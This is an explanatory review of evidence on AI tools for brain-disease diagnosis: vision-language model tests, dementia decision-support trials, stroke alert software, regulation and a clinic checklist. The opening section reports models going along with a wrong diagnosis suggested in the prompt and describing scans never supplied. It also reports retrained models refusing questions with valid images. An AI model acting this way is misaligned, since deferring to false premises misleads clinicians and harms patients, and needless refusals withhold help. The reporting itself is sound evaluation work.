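Developers can rerun a benchmark without the images and report the difference in scores, but the result depends on the instructions. GPT-5.1 scored lower on most kinds of question when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Developers who screen their questions by asking a model to guess will therefore miss some that it can answer without the image.

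A model's diagnosis should change if someone digitally removes a tumor from the scan. Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues cite an experiment in which models kept giving the original diagnosis after the lesion was gone. Prima did better on a related test. Its scores for encephalitis, recent stroke and brain swelling fell when Lyu and colleagues withheld the T2-weighted sequences, which show all three conditions.

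To test whether text could mislead the model, Zhao and colleagues asked it about abnormalities that weren't there in 320 examinations that radiologists had reported as normal. They also gave it 246 MRIs showing a glioma or a stroke and suggested either the right or the wrong diagnosis. The table gives the share of answers that matched the scan.

| Scan and prompt | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
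| Normal scan, neutral request | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Normal scan, prompt assumes a disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Normal scan, prompt assumes a disease and its location | 97.3% | 51.4% |
| Glioma or stroke, correct diagnosis suggested | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Glioma or stroke, wrong diagnosis suggested | 90.2% | 44.5% |

GPT-5.4 seemed almost perfect when the prompt contained the right diagnosis, but a wrong diagnosis in the prompt led it to answer incorrectly more than half the time. This matters in a hospital because doctors usually write down what they suspect when they order a scan. GPT-5.4 did better than it had with a wrong diagnosis when the team put misleading symptoms or history before a neutral question, scoring 70% to 86%. Neuro-VL scored 87% to 96% on the same test.

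Neuro-VL's resistance came from training. Early versions described diffusion scans that nobody had supplied and agreed with false assumptions in the question. The team then trained it to list the scans it had received before answering, and added examples in which the correct response was to reject a false premise. Because the test resembles those examples, it may overstate how well Neuro-VL would handle other kinds of misleading information.

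Models released after the Stanford experiments, including GPT-5.4, still fail some of these checks. In Miah, Haque and colleagues' *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), 14 vision-language models answered without relevant visual evidence 57% to 75% of the time. The team's detector measures how well an image matches the question and withholds answers when the match is poor, which cut the rate to 7.5%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) instead retrained ten models to refuse when images were blank or mismatched. The rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models also refused some questions when the image was fine.

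The retrained models no longer invented findings for blank images. Their remaining errors came mostly from images of the right kind that belonged to a different question. The equivalent in a hospital would be another patient's brain MRI, which a detector that only checks whether the image suits the question would probably also miss. Ordinary software is better suited to catching this mistake, by comparing the patient number on the scan with the one on the request before the model receives either.

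## Trials with patients: memory clinics and stroke units

Nearly all the scores so far come from stored scans and records. A model can score well on these without helping patients, because doctors may ignore its output, follow it when it is wrong, or have already reached the same conclusion. Few researchers have tested this. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment*, a 2026 review, found that only 8 of 71 studies compared AI directly with physicians. It also cites a 26% gain for neurologists who "used AI assistance". That figure apparently comes from the Boston University comparison, in which no neurologist saw the model's output.

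### PredictND in European memory clinics

The European project PredictND tested its software on new patients. The software combines a patient's demographics, cognitive tests, spinal fluid markers and MRI measurements, and compares them with those of past cases. On stored data from one specialist clinic, its classifier had a balanced accuracy of 82.3% across five groups: Alzheimer's disease, vascular dementia, dementia with Lewy bodies, frontotemporal dementia, and memory complaints with normal test results (*Data-Driven Differential Diagnosis of Dementia Using Multiclass Disease State Index Classifier*).

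The clinic study recruited 779 patients, of whom 747 completed at least 12 months of follow-up. A clinician diagnosed each patient and rated their own confidence from 0 to 100%, first without the tool and then with it. The diagnosis at follow-up served as the reference standard. According to *Impact of a Clinical Decision Support Tool on Dementia Diagnostics* (2019), clinicians changed their diagnosis for 13% of patients (about 97) after using the tool. Their accuracy didn't change significantly, but their confidence rose by three percentage points.

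A companion study, *Impact of a clinical decision support tool on prediction of progression* (Bruun, Frederiksen and colleagues, 2019), looked at predicting which patients without dementia would get worse. It followed 429 patients at four clinics for an average of 1.7 years. In that time, 21 of the 230 patients with memory complaints but normal test results developed MCI or dementia, and 63 of the 199 with MCI developed dementia.

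The tool gives each patient an index between 0 (like healthy people) and 1 (like people with Alzheimer's). It starts by scoring each test result separately:

fitness = FN ÷ (FN + FP)

FN and FP are the rates of false negatives and false positives if this patient's value were the cut-off. For example, if 60% of past Alzheimer's patients had less brain shrinkage than this patient and 5% of healthy people had more, the fitness is 0.60 ÷ 0.65, or 0.92.

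The index is the average of these scores, weighted by how well each test separates the two groups (sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1). If a memory test scores 0.9 with a weight of 0.65, and a rating of blood vessel damage scores 0.2 with a weight of 0.15, the index is (0.585 + 0.03) ÷ 0.80, or 0.77. The doctor also sees a colored diagram of how much each test contributed, so this tool's results are easier to question than a neural network's.

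The table compares four ways of predicting who would get worse. The last column is calculated from the number of patients who did.

| Patients | Doctors alone | Doctors with the tool | Tool alone | Predicting that nobody gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 429 | 76% | 77% | 79% | 80% |
| Memory complaints only (230) | 85% | 86% | 90% | 91% |
| MCI (199) | 66% | 67% | 65% | 68% |
| Index of 0.2 or below, or 0.8 or above (203) | 90% | 93% | 96% | About 91% |

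Accuracy is a poor measure for this task because most patients stayed stable. Predicting that nobody would get worse scores well but misses all 84 patients who did. Sensitivity, which is more informative, fell from 67% to 60% when doctors used the tool. They missed about six more of the patients who got worse and raised about eight fewer false alarms.

The result in the last row is the most encouraging. When the index was close to 0 or 1, the tool alone was significantly more accurate than the doctors alone. However, the doctors gained almost nothing from using it, and the published rates imply that only about 18 of these 203 patients got worse. The tool alone identified 14 of them, the doctors alone 12, and the doctors with the tool 11.

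The doctors' confidence still rose by an average of four points on a 0 to 100% scale, and rose somewhat more for right predictions (five points) than for wrong ones (two points). On a coarser scale of low, moderate and high, their confidence rose at least one step for 106 predictions, of which 83 (78%) were right. Since 77% of all predictions were right, a rise on the coarser scale was almost no help in judging whether the doctor was correct.

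Neither study had a control group in which doctors reviewed cases twice without the tool. A second review could by itself change some opinions and make doctors more confident in the rest. In the progression study, the second review came a median of 28 days after the first.

The follow-up was also short for such slow diseases. Bruun and colleagues describe a 76-year-old woman with MCI whose index was 0.51. Her doctor expected her to remain stable, but predicted Alzheimer's dementia after using the tool. She still had MCI after 24 months, so the researchers counted the change as a mistake. At three years, she was diagnosed with Alzheimer's dementia.

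### Brain volume reports

Simpler software measures the patient's brain on MRI and produces a report showing where it is smaller than expected for the patient's age. Several companies sell such reports in Europe. Hedderich, Schmitz-Koep and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of normative brain volume reports on the diagnosis of neurodegenerative dementia*, tested one on 112 consecutive patients referred to a Munich hospital for suspected dementia in 2017. Two trainee neuroradiologists read every MRI with and without the report, in random order and four weeks apart. The reference standard was a specialist's reading of each patient's FDG-PET scan, which showed signs of neurodegenerative disease in 57 patients.

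| | Reader 1, MRI only | Reader 1, with report | Reader 2, MRI only | Reader 2, with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease found (of 57) | 43 | 33 | 29 | 32 |
| False alarms (of 55) | 21 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 71% | 66% | 69% |

Neither reader's accuracy changed significantly. Reader 1 became much more cautious, making ten fewer correct detections and 13 fewer false alarms. Reader 2 changed little but became significantly more confident. The report also increased the readers' agreement on whether a patient had any neurodegenerative disease (kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.56) but reduced their agreement on whether the disease looked like Alzheimer's (from 0.56 to 0.29).

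Some cases may have been missed because the report marks only areas that differ clearly from a comparison group, here 26 healthy people. A patient with mild shrinkage could have a nearly blank map, which a reader might take as evidence of a healthy brain. The reference standard may also explain some of the misses. Sugar use usually falls before the brain shrinks, so some of these patients may have had nothing abnormal to see on MRI.

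An earlier study by the same group found that reports improved accuracy, but it used preselected patients. The gain disappeared with consecutive patients. Accuracy similarly fell when other teams moved from research volunteers to hospital scans.

### When doctors follow wrong advice

In PredictND's progression study, doctors changed 56 of their 429 predictions after using the tool, 29 from wrong to right and 27 from right to wrong. They were more willing to change wrong predictions, correcting 29 of 101 (29%), than right ones, of which they changed 27 of 328 (8%). The net gain was only two correct predictions because the doctors had started with more than three times as many right predictions as wrong ones.

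A tool therefore raises a good doctor's accuracy only if it is much more likely to correct a wrong diagnosis than to change a right one to a wrong one. It might help more if it gave advice only when its confidence was very high. Doctors would also have to believe the advice, and in the 203 clearest cases they often didn't. The same doctors ignored correct advice as well as following some that was wrong.

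Bruun and colleagues didn't control when the advice was wrong, so some of the 27 spoiled predictions may have come from taking a second look rather than from deference. Studies outside neurology have isolated the effect of advice on confidence more directly. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, primary care physicians and medical students judged images of eardrums, then received advice from an AI system that didn't exist. Their average confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale, with increases for every diagnosis and at every level of experience.

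*Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* reports a similar experiment with 21 dental professionals reading X-rays for early tooth decay. Their judgments moved toward the AI's, and they became more confident even in their wrong decisions. Confidence is therefore a poor main outcome for a trial, although it is the measure that dementia tools have most reliably been shown to improve.

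### Dementia trials since 2025

Two recent randomized trials in primary care tested software that searches medical records for people who may have undiagnosed dementia. Finding these people is a simpler task than identifying the cause of their dementia, but the trials measured what doctors did with the results.

In *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*, Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues (2025) randomized nine clinics in Indianapolis with 5,325 eligible patients aged 65 and over. Three clinics provided usual care. In three others, a machine learning algorithm analyzed each patient's record and sent the doctor a message if the risk was high. The last three used the algorithm and also invited patients to fill in a ten-question form about their memory and daily life. The outcome was a new diagnosis of MCI or dementia within a year.

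| Clinics | Patients | New diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 1,724 | 12.4% |
| Algorithm | 1,300 | 10.3% |
| Algorithm and questionnaire | 2,301 | 15.4% |

The algorithm alone didn't increase diagnoses, and its slightly lower figure could have been due to chance. The combination raised the odds of a diagnosis by 31%, adjusted for age, sex, race and ethnicity. That equals about 31 more diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Regenstrief Institute's *Zero-cost, AI-driven digital detection identifies Alzheimer's and related dementias* (2025) says the *rate* rose by 31%, but the rise from 12.4% to 15.4% is 24%. The release also leaves out the result for the algorithm alone.

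The algorithm did identify people at risk, since the patients it flagged were more likely to be diagnosed in all three groups, including the clinics where doctors never saw its results. Telling doctors about the risk was evidently not enough to change what they did. It is unclear why the questionnaire helped, since only 21% of patients in the clinics that used it completed it. Boustani and colleagues suggest it made doctors trust the algorithm more. No clinic used the questionnaire alone, so the algorithm may have added nothing.

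The trial counted diagnoses but didn't check whether they were correct or whether patients were better off. With only three clinics in each group, differences between clinics could also account for some of the gain, although the team estimates that these differences explained less than 1% of the variation.

The second trial, *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High-Risk Patients in Primary Care* (Barnes, Karliner and colleagues, 2025), used an algorithm called eRADAR to pick out 4,688 high-risk patients at two US health systems. It then randomized doctors' practices to usual care or to offering these patients a "brain health" visit. Only about 30% of the patients who received an offer completed the visit, and about half of those who did appeared to have undiagnosed impairment. Completion was much lower among older, Black, Asian and Spanish-speaking patients, so even an algorithm that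 is equally accurate for every group could help some groups far less than others. These results are preliminary and don't include the effect on diagnoses or health.

PredictND's successor for the harder task of finding the cause is PROMINENT, a European project involving several of the same researchers. *Evaluation and Validation of a Precision Medicine Platform in Neurodegenerative Disease (PROMINENT)* (Sannemann, Rhodius-Meester and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for two clinicians at each of seven memory clinics to review the records of 50 past patients, once with the tool and once without. The main outcomes are how many tests the clinicians need to reach a diagnosis and how confident they are. Sparing a patient a spinal tap or a PET scan would be a benefit, but because the study uses past patients, it can't show whether anyone's treatment improves.

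### How stroke software alerts a team

The evidence for stroke software is much stronger. Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. If the artery is large, a specialist can often remove the clot by threading a device through a blood vessel, usually from the groin. This treatment, called thrombectomy, can prevent severe disability, but it works less well the longer it is delayed.

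Doctors find the blockage with CT angiography, a CT scan taken after an injection of dye that makes the arteries visible. In a busy hospital, the scan may wait for a radiologist, who calls a neurologist, who calls the thrombectomy team. Programs such as Viz.ai speed this up. The scanner sends the images to a remote server, where an algorithm looks for a blocked large artery. If it finds one, it alerts the whole team on their phones, and they can view the scan and message each other in the same app. The process takes less than five minutes on average.

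*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of Viz.ai at four Houston-area hospitals. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts without the software and switches it on at a different time. The researchers randomized the order, except that the main academic hospital went last. Staggering the start dates separates the effect of the software from gradual improvements that would have happened anyway, which a simple before-and-after comparison can't do.

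The trial included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, 140 before the software was active and 103 after. The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell from 100 minutes to 88. After adjustment, the software saved 11.2 minutes, with a plausible range of 4 to 18. Most of the saving came between the CT scan and the procedure, where the team has to coordinate. The trial can't separate the algorithm's effect from that of the shared messaging, because both started on the same day.

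The effect on patients is less certain. After 90 days, 42% of patients in the software group could live independently, compared with 32% before, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.3 (confidence interval 0.42 to 4.0), so the trial was too small to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm.

Deaths fell from 44 of 140 patients (31%) to 13 of 103 (13%), a significant difference that 11 minutes are very unlikely to explain. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues say the reason isn't clear. They note that the later group had slightly fewer blockages of the internal carotid artery and fewer serious brain bleeds, though neither difference was significant.

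### Software in English hospitals

The largest evaluation so far covers all 107 hospitals in England that admit patients with acute stroke. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 hospitals that introduced the program Brainomix 360 Stroke with the other 81. The study was observational, so hospitals and patients were not assigned at random. The table shows the share of stroke patients who received thrombectomy and the share who received thrombolysis, which uses a drug to dissolve clots.

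| Hospitals | Period | Thrombectomy | Thrombolysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 with the software | Before (January 2019 to February 2020) | 2.3% | 15.0% |
| | After (January 2022 to February 2023) | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| 81 others | Before | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| | After | 2.6% | 9.2% |

NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that thrombectomy rates doubled at the 26 evaluation hospitals. Rates also rose by more than half at other hospitals. If the evaluation hospitals had only matched that rise, their rate would have reached 3.3% (the same absolute rise) or 3.7% (the same relative rise). The software can account for roughly 9 to 13 extra thrombectomies per 1,000 stroke patients, out of a rise of 23. The true effect could be larger, because 69% of the other hospitals had also started using AI software by the end of the second period. It could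 be smaller, because hospitals that volunteer for an evaluation may already be improving faster.

Nagaratnam and colleagues also compared individual patients treated at the 26 hospitals after the software arrived. Doctors used it for 15,377 patients and did not use it for the other 13,293. Patients whose scans it analyzed were more likely to get a thrombectomy (5.9% against 3.4%). Among patients who needed a transfer to a specialist center, those whose scans it analyzed left the first hospital after a median of 128 minutes, against 192 minutes for the rest.

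These figures need more caution than the comparison between hospitals. Some hospitals' systems may have required a doctor to send the scan to the software, and doctors are more likely to do that for patients who already look like candidates for treatment. The thrombolysis results suggest that this happened. Patients reviewed with the software were about twice as likely to get the drug (17.7% against 9.0%), and the gap remained after adjustment for age, stroke severity and other factors. If the software had caused the gap, the hospitals' overall thrombolysis rate should have risen sharply, but it fell by about as much as it did elsewhere. The 64 minutes may therefore partly reflect which patients the doctors chose.

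Patients reviewed with the software were slightly more likely to leave the hospital with little or no disability (47.1% against 45.6%), and 10.5% of each group died there. The researchers had planned to measure disability after six months, but the national registry recorded it for only 23% of patients. Four of the authors work for Brainomix and hold share options in it, but independent investigators ran the analysis.

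A better comparison in England is now unlikely. The health service had introduced AI tools at all its stroke centers by summer 2024, before these results came out, so no hospitals remain as a control group.

### Missed blockages and what incident reports leave out

The Houston trial couldn't measure the most serious error, a blockage that the software misses. It included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it would have left out any patient whose blockage nobody noticed in time.

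Some misses follow from the software's design. Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues (2022), in *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software*, tested the program on blockages in two places, the internal carotid artery and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery. In the Houston trial, 81 of the 243 treated patients (a third) had a blockage elsewhere, most often in the second segment of the middle cerebral artery. A program that covered only the first two places would have sent no alert for these patients.

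In April 2022, the FDA wrote to health care providers about software that flags suspected blockages in the brain's large arteries. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), says that information from real-world use suggested some providers didn't know what the programs were for. The FDA had authorized them for triage, meaning that they can move a suspicious scan up the queue. They can't rule out a blockage, they may not cover every artery, and a radiologist still has to read every scan. The FDA warned that using the software to make a diagnosis could lead to missed cases, injury or death, and it repeated its advice in July 2023.

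Doctors also defer to the software when they treat the absence of an alert as a normal result. Vivek Bansal, a physician quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, suggested that any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing under severe time pressure. Even when doctors use the software properly, moving flagged scans to the front of the queue pushes the others back, so a missed blockage may wait longer than it would have without the software.

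The FDA's letter doesn't give the number of patients harmed. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain incidents to the agency, while reporting is voluntary for individual doctors. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. They can show that a type of failure exists, but not how common it is.

The database doesn't record how often hospitals use a device. Twenty reports of missed blockages would be alarming if the software had read 1,000 scans but reassuring if it had read a million. A popular program may have more reports than a worse one that few hospitals use.

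Many failures also go unreported. If a radiologist finds the blockage a few minutes after the software missed it, the patient may come to no harm and nobody has much reason to file a report. If the radiologist misses it too, nobody may ever learn that the software failed. A company may recall a program because of a specific fault, such as an error in how it handles certain image files, but a program that has never been recalled may still miss blockages often.

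A hospital can get the missing number by comparing the software's output with the radiologist's final reading for every scan, flagged or not. Karamchandani and colleagues did this across a large US stroke network in 2021.

### Why stroke came first

Stroke software has to find only a blocked artery, which a specialist can confirm on the same scan within minutes. Thrombectomy was already a proven treatment, so a faster diagnosis was clearly useful. Researchers could also measure the benefit quickly, in minutes saved and in disability after 90 days. Hospitals had further reasons to take part, because US stroke centers have to track their treatment times to keep their certification, and from 2021 Medicare paid extra when they used this type of software.

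Dementia trials have none of these advantages. Many patients have mixed disease, an autopsy may come only years later, and the amyloid-clearing drugs take many months to show an effect. A trial would have to be long to measure health outcomes, or large to measure accuracy. If doctors alone identify the right cause in 70% of patients and a tool raises this to 75%, a trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably, and more if it randomized whole clinics. The Houston trial detected an 11-minute gain with 243 patients in total.

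A dementia trial could still use the stepped-wedge design, with memory clinics starting to use a tool one after another. Its main outcome should be the share of patients whose final diagnosis matches tests that the tool and the doctor hadn't seen, such as amyloid PET for Alzheimer's and a spinal fluid test for the misfolded protein in Lewy body disease. Every patient would need both tests, including those whose doctors saw no need for them, or the trial would miss diagnostic errors.

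The trial would also need to record what doctors did next, such as whether they avoided antipsychotics in Lewy body disease and started treatment for early Alzheimer's sooner. Within months, researchers could count these decisions, the scans and spinal taps that patients avoided, and the drugs they received for a disease they didn't have. Slower outcomes, such as falls, hospital stays and how long people can keep living at home, would require following the same patients for several years.

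## What to check before a clinic uses such a system

Few clinics can run a trial like the Houston stroke study, so most will have to decide from the manufacturer's evidence, the regulator's decision and their own tests. Regulators check less than many buyers assume, and the device rules in the US, the EU and the UK don't require hospitals to measure a model's accuracy on their own patients before using it.

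### What US clearance requires

Companies usually bring diagnostic software to the US market through 510(k) clearance. They must show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must raise no new kinds of safety question and leave the new product at least as safe and effective. Depending on the product, the evidence may be a comparison of measurements, an accuracy test on stored scans or a reader study. Companies don't normally have to show that doctors make better decisions with the product or that patients benefit.

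NeuroQuant PET, which the FDA cleared in August 2026, has a narrow task. It divides an amyloid PET scan into regions and calculates each region's tracer uptake relative to a reference region. For three common tracers, it also gives the amount of amyloid in centiloids, so that doctors can compare scans made with different tracers and machines. Imaging Technology News describes it as an aid to physicians interpreting PET scans of people with cognitive impairment and other neurological conditions.

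A company could test such a product by checking that its centiloid values match those from an established method, but that wouldn't show whether doctors who use it identify the cause of dementia more often. A patient with amyloid can also have Lewy body disease.

"FDA-cleared" means little without the statement of intended use. Stroke teams that used triage software as a diagnostic test went beyond its intended use. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes along with the product, which lets a company update its model within set limits without a new application. The version in a hospital may differ from the one in the published study.

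### Rules in the EU and the UK

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher. An independent organization called a notified body must review the manufacturer's evidence before the product goes on sale, and the manufacturer must keep collecting data afterward. The AI Act adds duties for these products, including checks on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. As of late 2026, the Medical Device Regulation still determines whether a dementia tool can go on sale.

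In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 follow older EU directives and place some software in a lower risk class than current EU law does. Great Britain also still accepts products with the European CE mark. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents. The regulator, the MHRA, set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

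### Four standards for studies

Since regulators leave much of the judgment to buyers, a clinic has to read the studies itself. Four sets of guidelines can help.

| Guideline | What it is for | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging a prediction model | 16 questions on how the team built the model and 18 on how it tested it, covering patients and data, inputs, outcome and analysis |
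| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting a study that builds or tests a prediction model | 27 items, including missing data, calibration, fairness and access to code |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Reporting a study of diagnostic accuracy | 40 items, including how patients entered the study, the reference standard and how the team divided its data |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Reporting a first, small study in live care | 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, including how clinicians used the advice, errors and changes to the software during the study |

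PROBAST+AI is the only one of the four designed to judge how good the evidence is. The others are reporting checklists, so a team can follow them faithfully and still describe a bad study. For example, researchers who split MRI slices at random and say so have reported their method properly, but a reviewer using PROBAST+AI should conclude that the reported accuracy is unreliable.

Omarov reviewed 123 studies of AI for brain imaging and found that their reporting was still not consistently transparent, despite a growing number of standards. The review couldn't rank the methods, partly because information on how teams had validated their models was incomplete. Nobody else checked how Omarov selected and graded the studies.

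### What experts agreed for memory clinics

General guidelines on healthcare AI don't cover the particular problems of a memory clinic. The Deep Dementia Phenotyping (DEMON) Network, a research collaboration of clinicians, computer scientists and companies, tried to address this. According to Dementia Researcher's *AI Neuroimaging Tools for Memory Clinics* (2026), the network's team searched for existing guidance on healthcare AI and found 30 documents, 18 of them guidelines and the rest policies or legal frameworks. Only five covered brain imaging, and none dealt specifically with memory clinics.

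The team published its own recommendations, called Neuro-AIM, in October 2026. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of anonymous questionnaires and see the group's views between rounds. Dementia Researcher lists 16 voting members: six clinicians, six academic researchers and four people from industry. Of these, 14 completed all three rounds. A patient and public representative helped shape the questions.

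The panel agreed on eight statements. Clarke, Huybrechts and colleagues (2025), in *From research to clinical practice*, the preprint of the study, group them under four themes:

- the purpose of the tools
- their quality, including how developers should test them
- how they should work with clinicians and memory clinics
- privacy and ethics

The panel reached strong consensus (more than 70% agreement) on six statements and moderate consensus (50% to 69%) on two. With 14 people voting, strong consensus would require at least ten votes and moderate consensus at least seven.

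The statements are a useful list of what a buyer should ask about. They record what a small group thinks a good tool needs, but they don't show that tools meeting those needs improve diagnosis. Industry had a quarter of the votes, and one of the paper's authors works for icometrix, a company that sells brain imaging software.

### Conditional support for side-effect software

In September 2026, a second expert panel, made up of neuroradiologists and Alzheimer's clinicians, gave conditional support to software with a narrower use, detecting amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA) on MRI. ARIA are swelling or small bleeds in the brain that amyloid-clearing drugs can cause. Patients on these drugs have repeated MRI scans, which help doctors decide whether to continue, pause or change the dose. Imaging Technology News' *AI May Help Detect ARIA on MRI During Alzheimer's Therapy* (2026) reports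 the panel's estimate that treating 10% of Americans with MCI or early Alzheimer's dementia could add 7 to 8 million MRI examinations. Radiologists tired by this workload could miss subtle changes.

The software helps radiologists find more ARIA but also causes more false alarms. According to 何 (2026), in *AI 輔助阿茲海默症 MRI 異常偵測 提升患者治療安全性*, a Taiwanese news report on the panel's statement, the software raised sensitivity by about 16 percentage points for swelling and 10 for bleeds, while specificity fell by 3% to 9%. In one such study, described in AuntMinnie's *AI improves accuracy of brain MRI for amyloid abnormality monitoring*, 16 radiologists read scans with and without a program called icobrain aria. The scans came from 199 patients in trials of the antibody aducanumab.

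Suppose that 50 of 1,000 monitoring scans show swelling. At those rates, radiologists using the software would find eight more of the 50 and raise 29 to 86 more false alarms among the other 950. The panel judged that finding the extra cases was worth the added false alarms, which is reasonable for a side effect that can become dangerous if treatment continues. Accepting more false alarms would be harder to defend for a tool used to diagnose the cause of dementia, because a false alarm could lead to the wrong treatment.

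The panel's main condition was that a radiologist must read every scan and remain responsible for the diagnosis. It also asked hospitals to standardize their MRI settings, test the software locally, train radiologists, audit the results and contribute to patient registries. One reason for this caution is that the commercial programs differ in FDA status, abilities and supporting evidence.

*Lecanemab in practice*, a 2026 study of patients taking the drug, shows why local testing matters. The researchers used a program that detects small bleeds. Its developers had built it mainly for one type of MRI sequence, but the hospital preferred another that is more sensitive to bleeding. The researchers had to correct the program's findings by hand.

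### Ten new clinics in the UK

A British project announced in November 2026 plans to build AI tools inside the clinics that will use them. Dementia Researcher's *BRAINIAC* (2026) describes a six-year, £20 million effort led by the University of Exeter, with ten new NHS brain health clinics across the four UK nations. The first should open in 2029. The project will combine blood tests, scans, genetics, health records and digital memory tests, and evaluate the resulting tools with more than 1,700 patients. Hospitals will be able to train models together without sharing patient records.

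The project aims to make assessment and diagnosis 30% to 50% faster and to flag more than 40% of the people assessed as being at early risk, before they have symptoms. Neither target measures accuracy. New clinics with more staff and better blood tests could be faster without AI, so the project will need comparison clinics. The project could also flag more than 40% of people by lowering a cut-off. Finding out whether the flagged people were at higher risk will take years of follow-up.

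If the project develops and tests a tool in the same ten clinics, it may also end up with another internal test. It could avoid this by, for example, training on eight clinics and testing only on the other two.

### Steps 1 to 7: the evidence on paper

A clinic can check the evidence for a tool in ten steps. The first seven require only documents from the developer, and a serious failure in any of them is a reason to skip local tests.

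1. The intended patients and the decision. The developer should state who the tool is for and what a doctor will do differently because of it, such as ordering a spinal fluid test for Lewy body disease. The tested patients should match that description and the regulator's statement of intended use. A vague purpose such as "supporting clinicians" is a warning sign, and so is a study that excluded mixed disease, as AIDD's did. Digital memory tests have had similar problems. *Acceptable standards for clinic-based digital cognitive assessments* (2025) reports that differences in their performance and intended use had caused confusion about what they were good for.

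2. The reference standard. The best evidence uses autopsies or a biomarker for each disease, with results that don't depend on the tool's inputs. A specialist's diagnosis may be the only option for some syndromes, but the specialist shouldn't have used the same scan or memory score that the tool receives. The developer should also rerun the test without any inputs that record an earlier doctor's opinion. A large drop in accuracy means the tool was partly repeating that opinion.

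3. The patient-level split. The developer should confirm that each person's data went into only one of the training, validation and test sets, and that nobody appeared in two combined cohorts under different numbers. Warning signs include an accuracy above 95%, or a paper that counts images but not people. The clinic can also ask for a rerun with random diagnoses, which should score no better than guessing.

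4. An external test for each disease. Every disease the tool can name needs its own sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, from hospitals that supplied no training data. Those hospitals must contribute patients with the disease and patients with the conditions that resemble it. A single averaged score doesn't pass, and neither does a test on ADNI, which can check only Alzheimer's disease. If the evidence is good for some diseases and missing for others, the clinic can ask the developer to hide the untested outputs.

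5. Calibration. The tool's probabilities have to be right for the clinic's own mix of diseases. If only the prevalence differs between the training data and the clinic, there is a simple correction:

   new odds = old odds × (odds of the disease in the clinic ÷ odds of the disease in the training data)

Suppose 80% of the training patients had Alzheimer's disease (odds of 4), but only 50% of the clinic's patients do (odds of 1). A score of 90% has odds of 9, which the lower prevalence reduces to 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%. A developer who reports only AUROC has given no evidence about calibration. The Boston University model and Prima were trained with extra weight on rare diseases, which is a reason to expect their scores for those diseases to be too high.

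6. Missing tests. The developer should report accuracy and calibration for each combination of tests that the clinic's patients usually have. The clinic therefore has to know what those combinations are. Stewart and Calvert (2026), in *Use of Neuroimaging in NHS Borders Memory Assessment Clinic*, show a cheap way to find out. They read the first assessment letters of patients referred to a Scottish service over three months and recorded whether each patient had a scan and whether the doctor had explained the decision. A clinic can also send the tool a nearly empty record, or a request with no scan attached. A confident diagnosis in reply is a failure.

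7. Subgroups. The developer should give the rates of missed cases and false alarms for women and men, for ethnic groups and for people with less schooling, all at the cut-off the clinic will use. Separate AUROCs don't pass, because they can hide a gap in missed cases. Small groups are another problem. With 30 patients who have the disease, a measured sensitivity of 85% has a margin of error of about 13 points, which could hide a serious gap.

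### Step 8: silent running on local patients

Next, the clinic runs the tool on its own patients without showing the results to their doctors. This quickly exposes practical faults, such as scans the software can't process or a diagnosis it gives to far more patients than expected. The Oxford Brain Health Clinic had to do some of this work when it adapted UK Biobank's imaging methods for memory clinic patients. *From Big Data to the Clinic* (2025) describes the quality checks and dementia measurements it added.

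Measuring accuracy takes much longer. The number of patients with the disease that a clinic needs for a given margin of error, with 95% confidence, is approximately

patients needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

A clinic needs about 100 patients with Lewy body dementia to measure a sensitivity of 85% to within 7 percentage points at 95% confidence (3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.0049). If 5% of the people referred to the clinic have the disease, finding 100 of them takes about 2,000 consecutive referrals.

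| Margin of error | Patients with Lewy body dementia | Consecutive referrals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 49 | 980 |
| 7 points | 100 | 2,000 |
| 5 points | 196 | 3,920 |

A clinic with 500 new patients a year would need four years to see enough patients for the middle row. It could instead use the records of 100 people already diagnosed with Lewy body dementia, but that would leave out patients whose doctors missed the disease, and those patients need the tool most.

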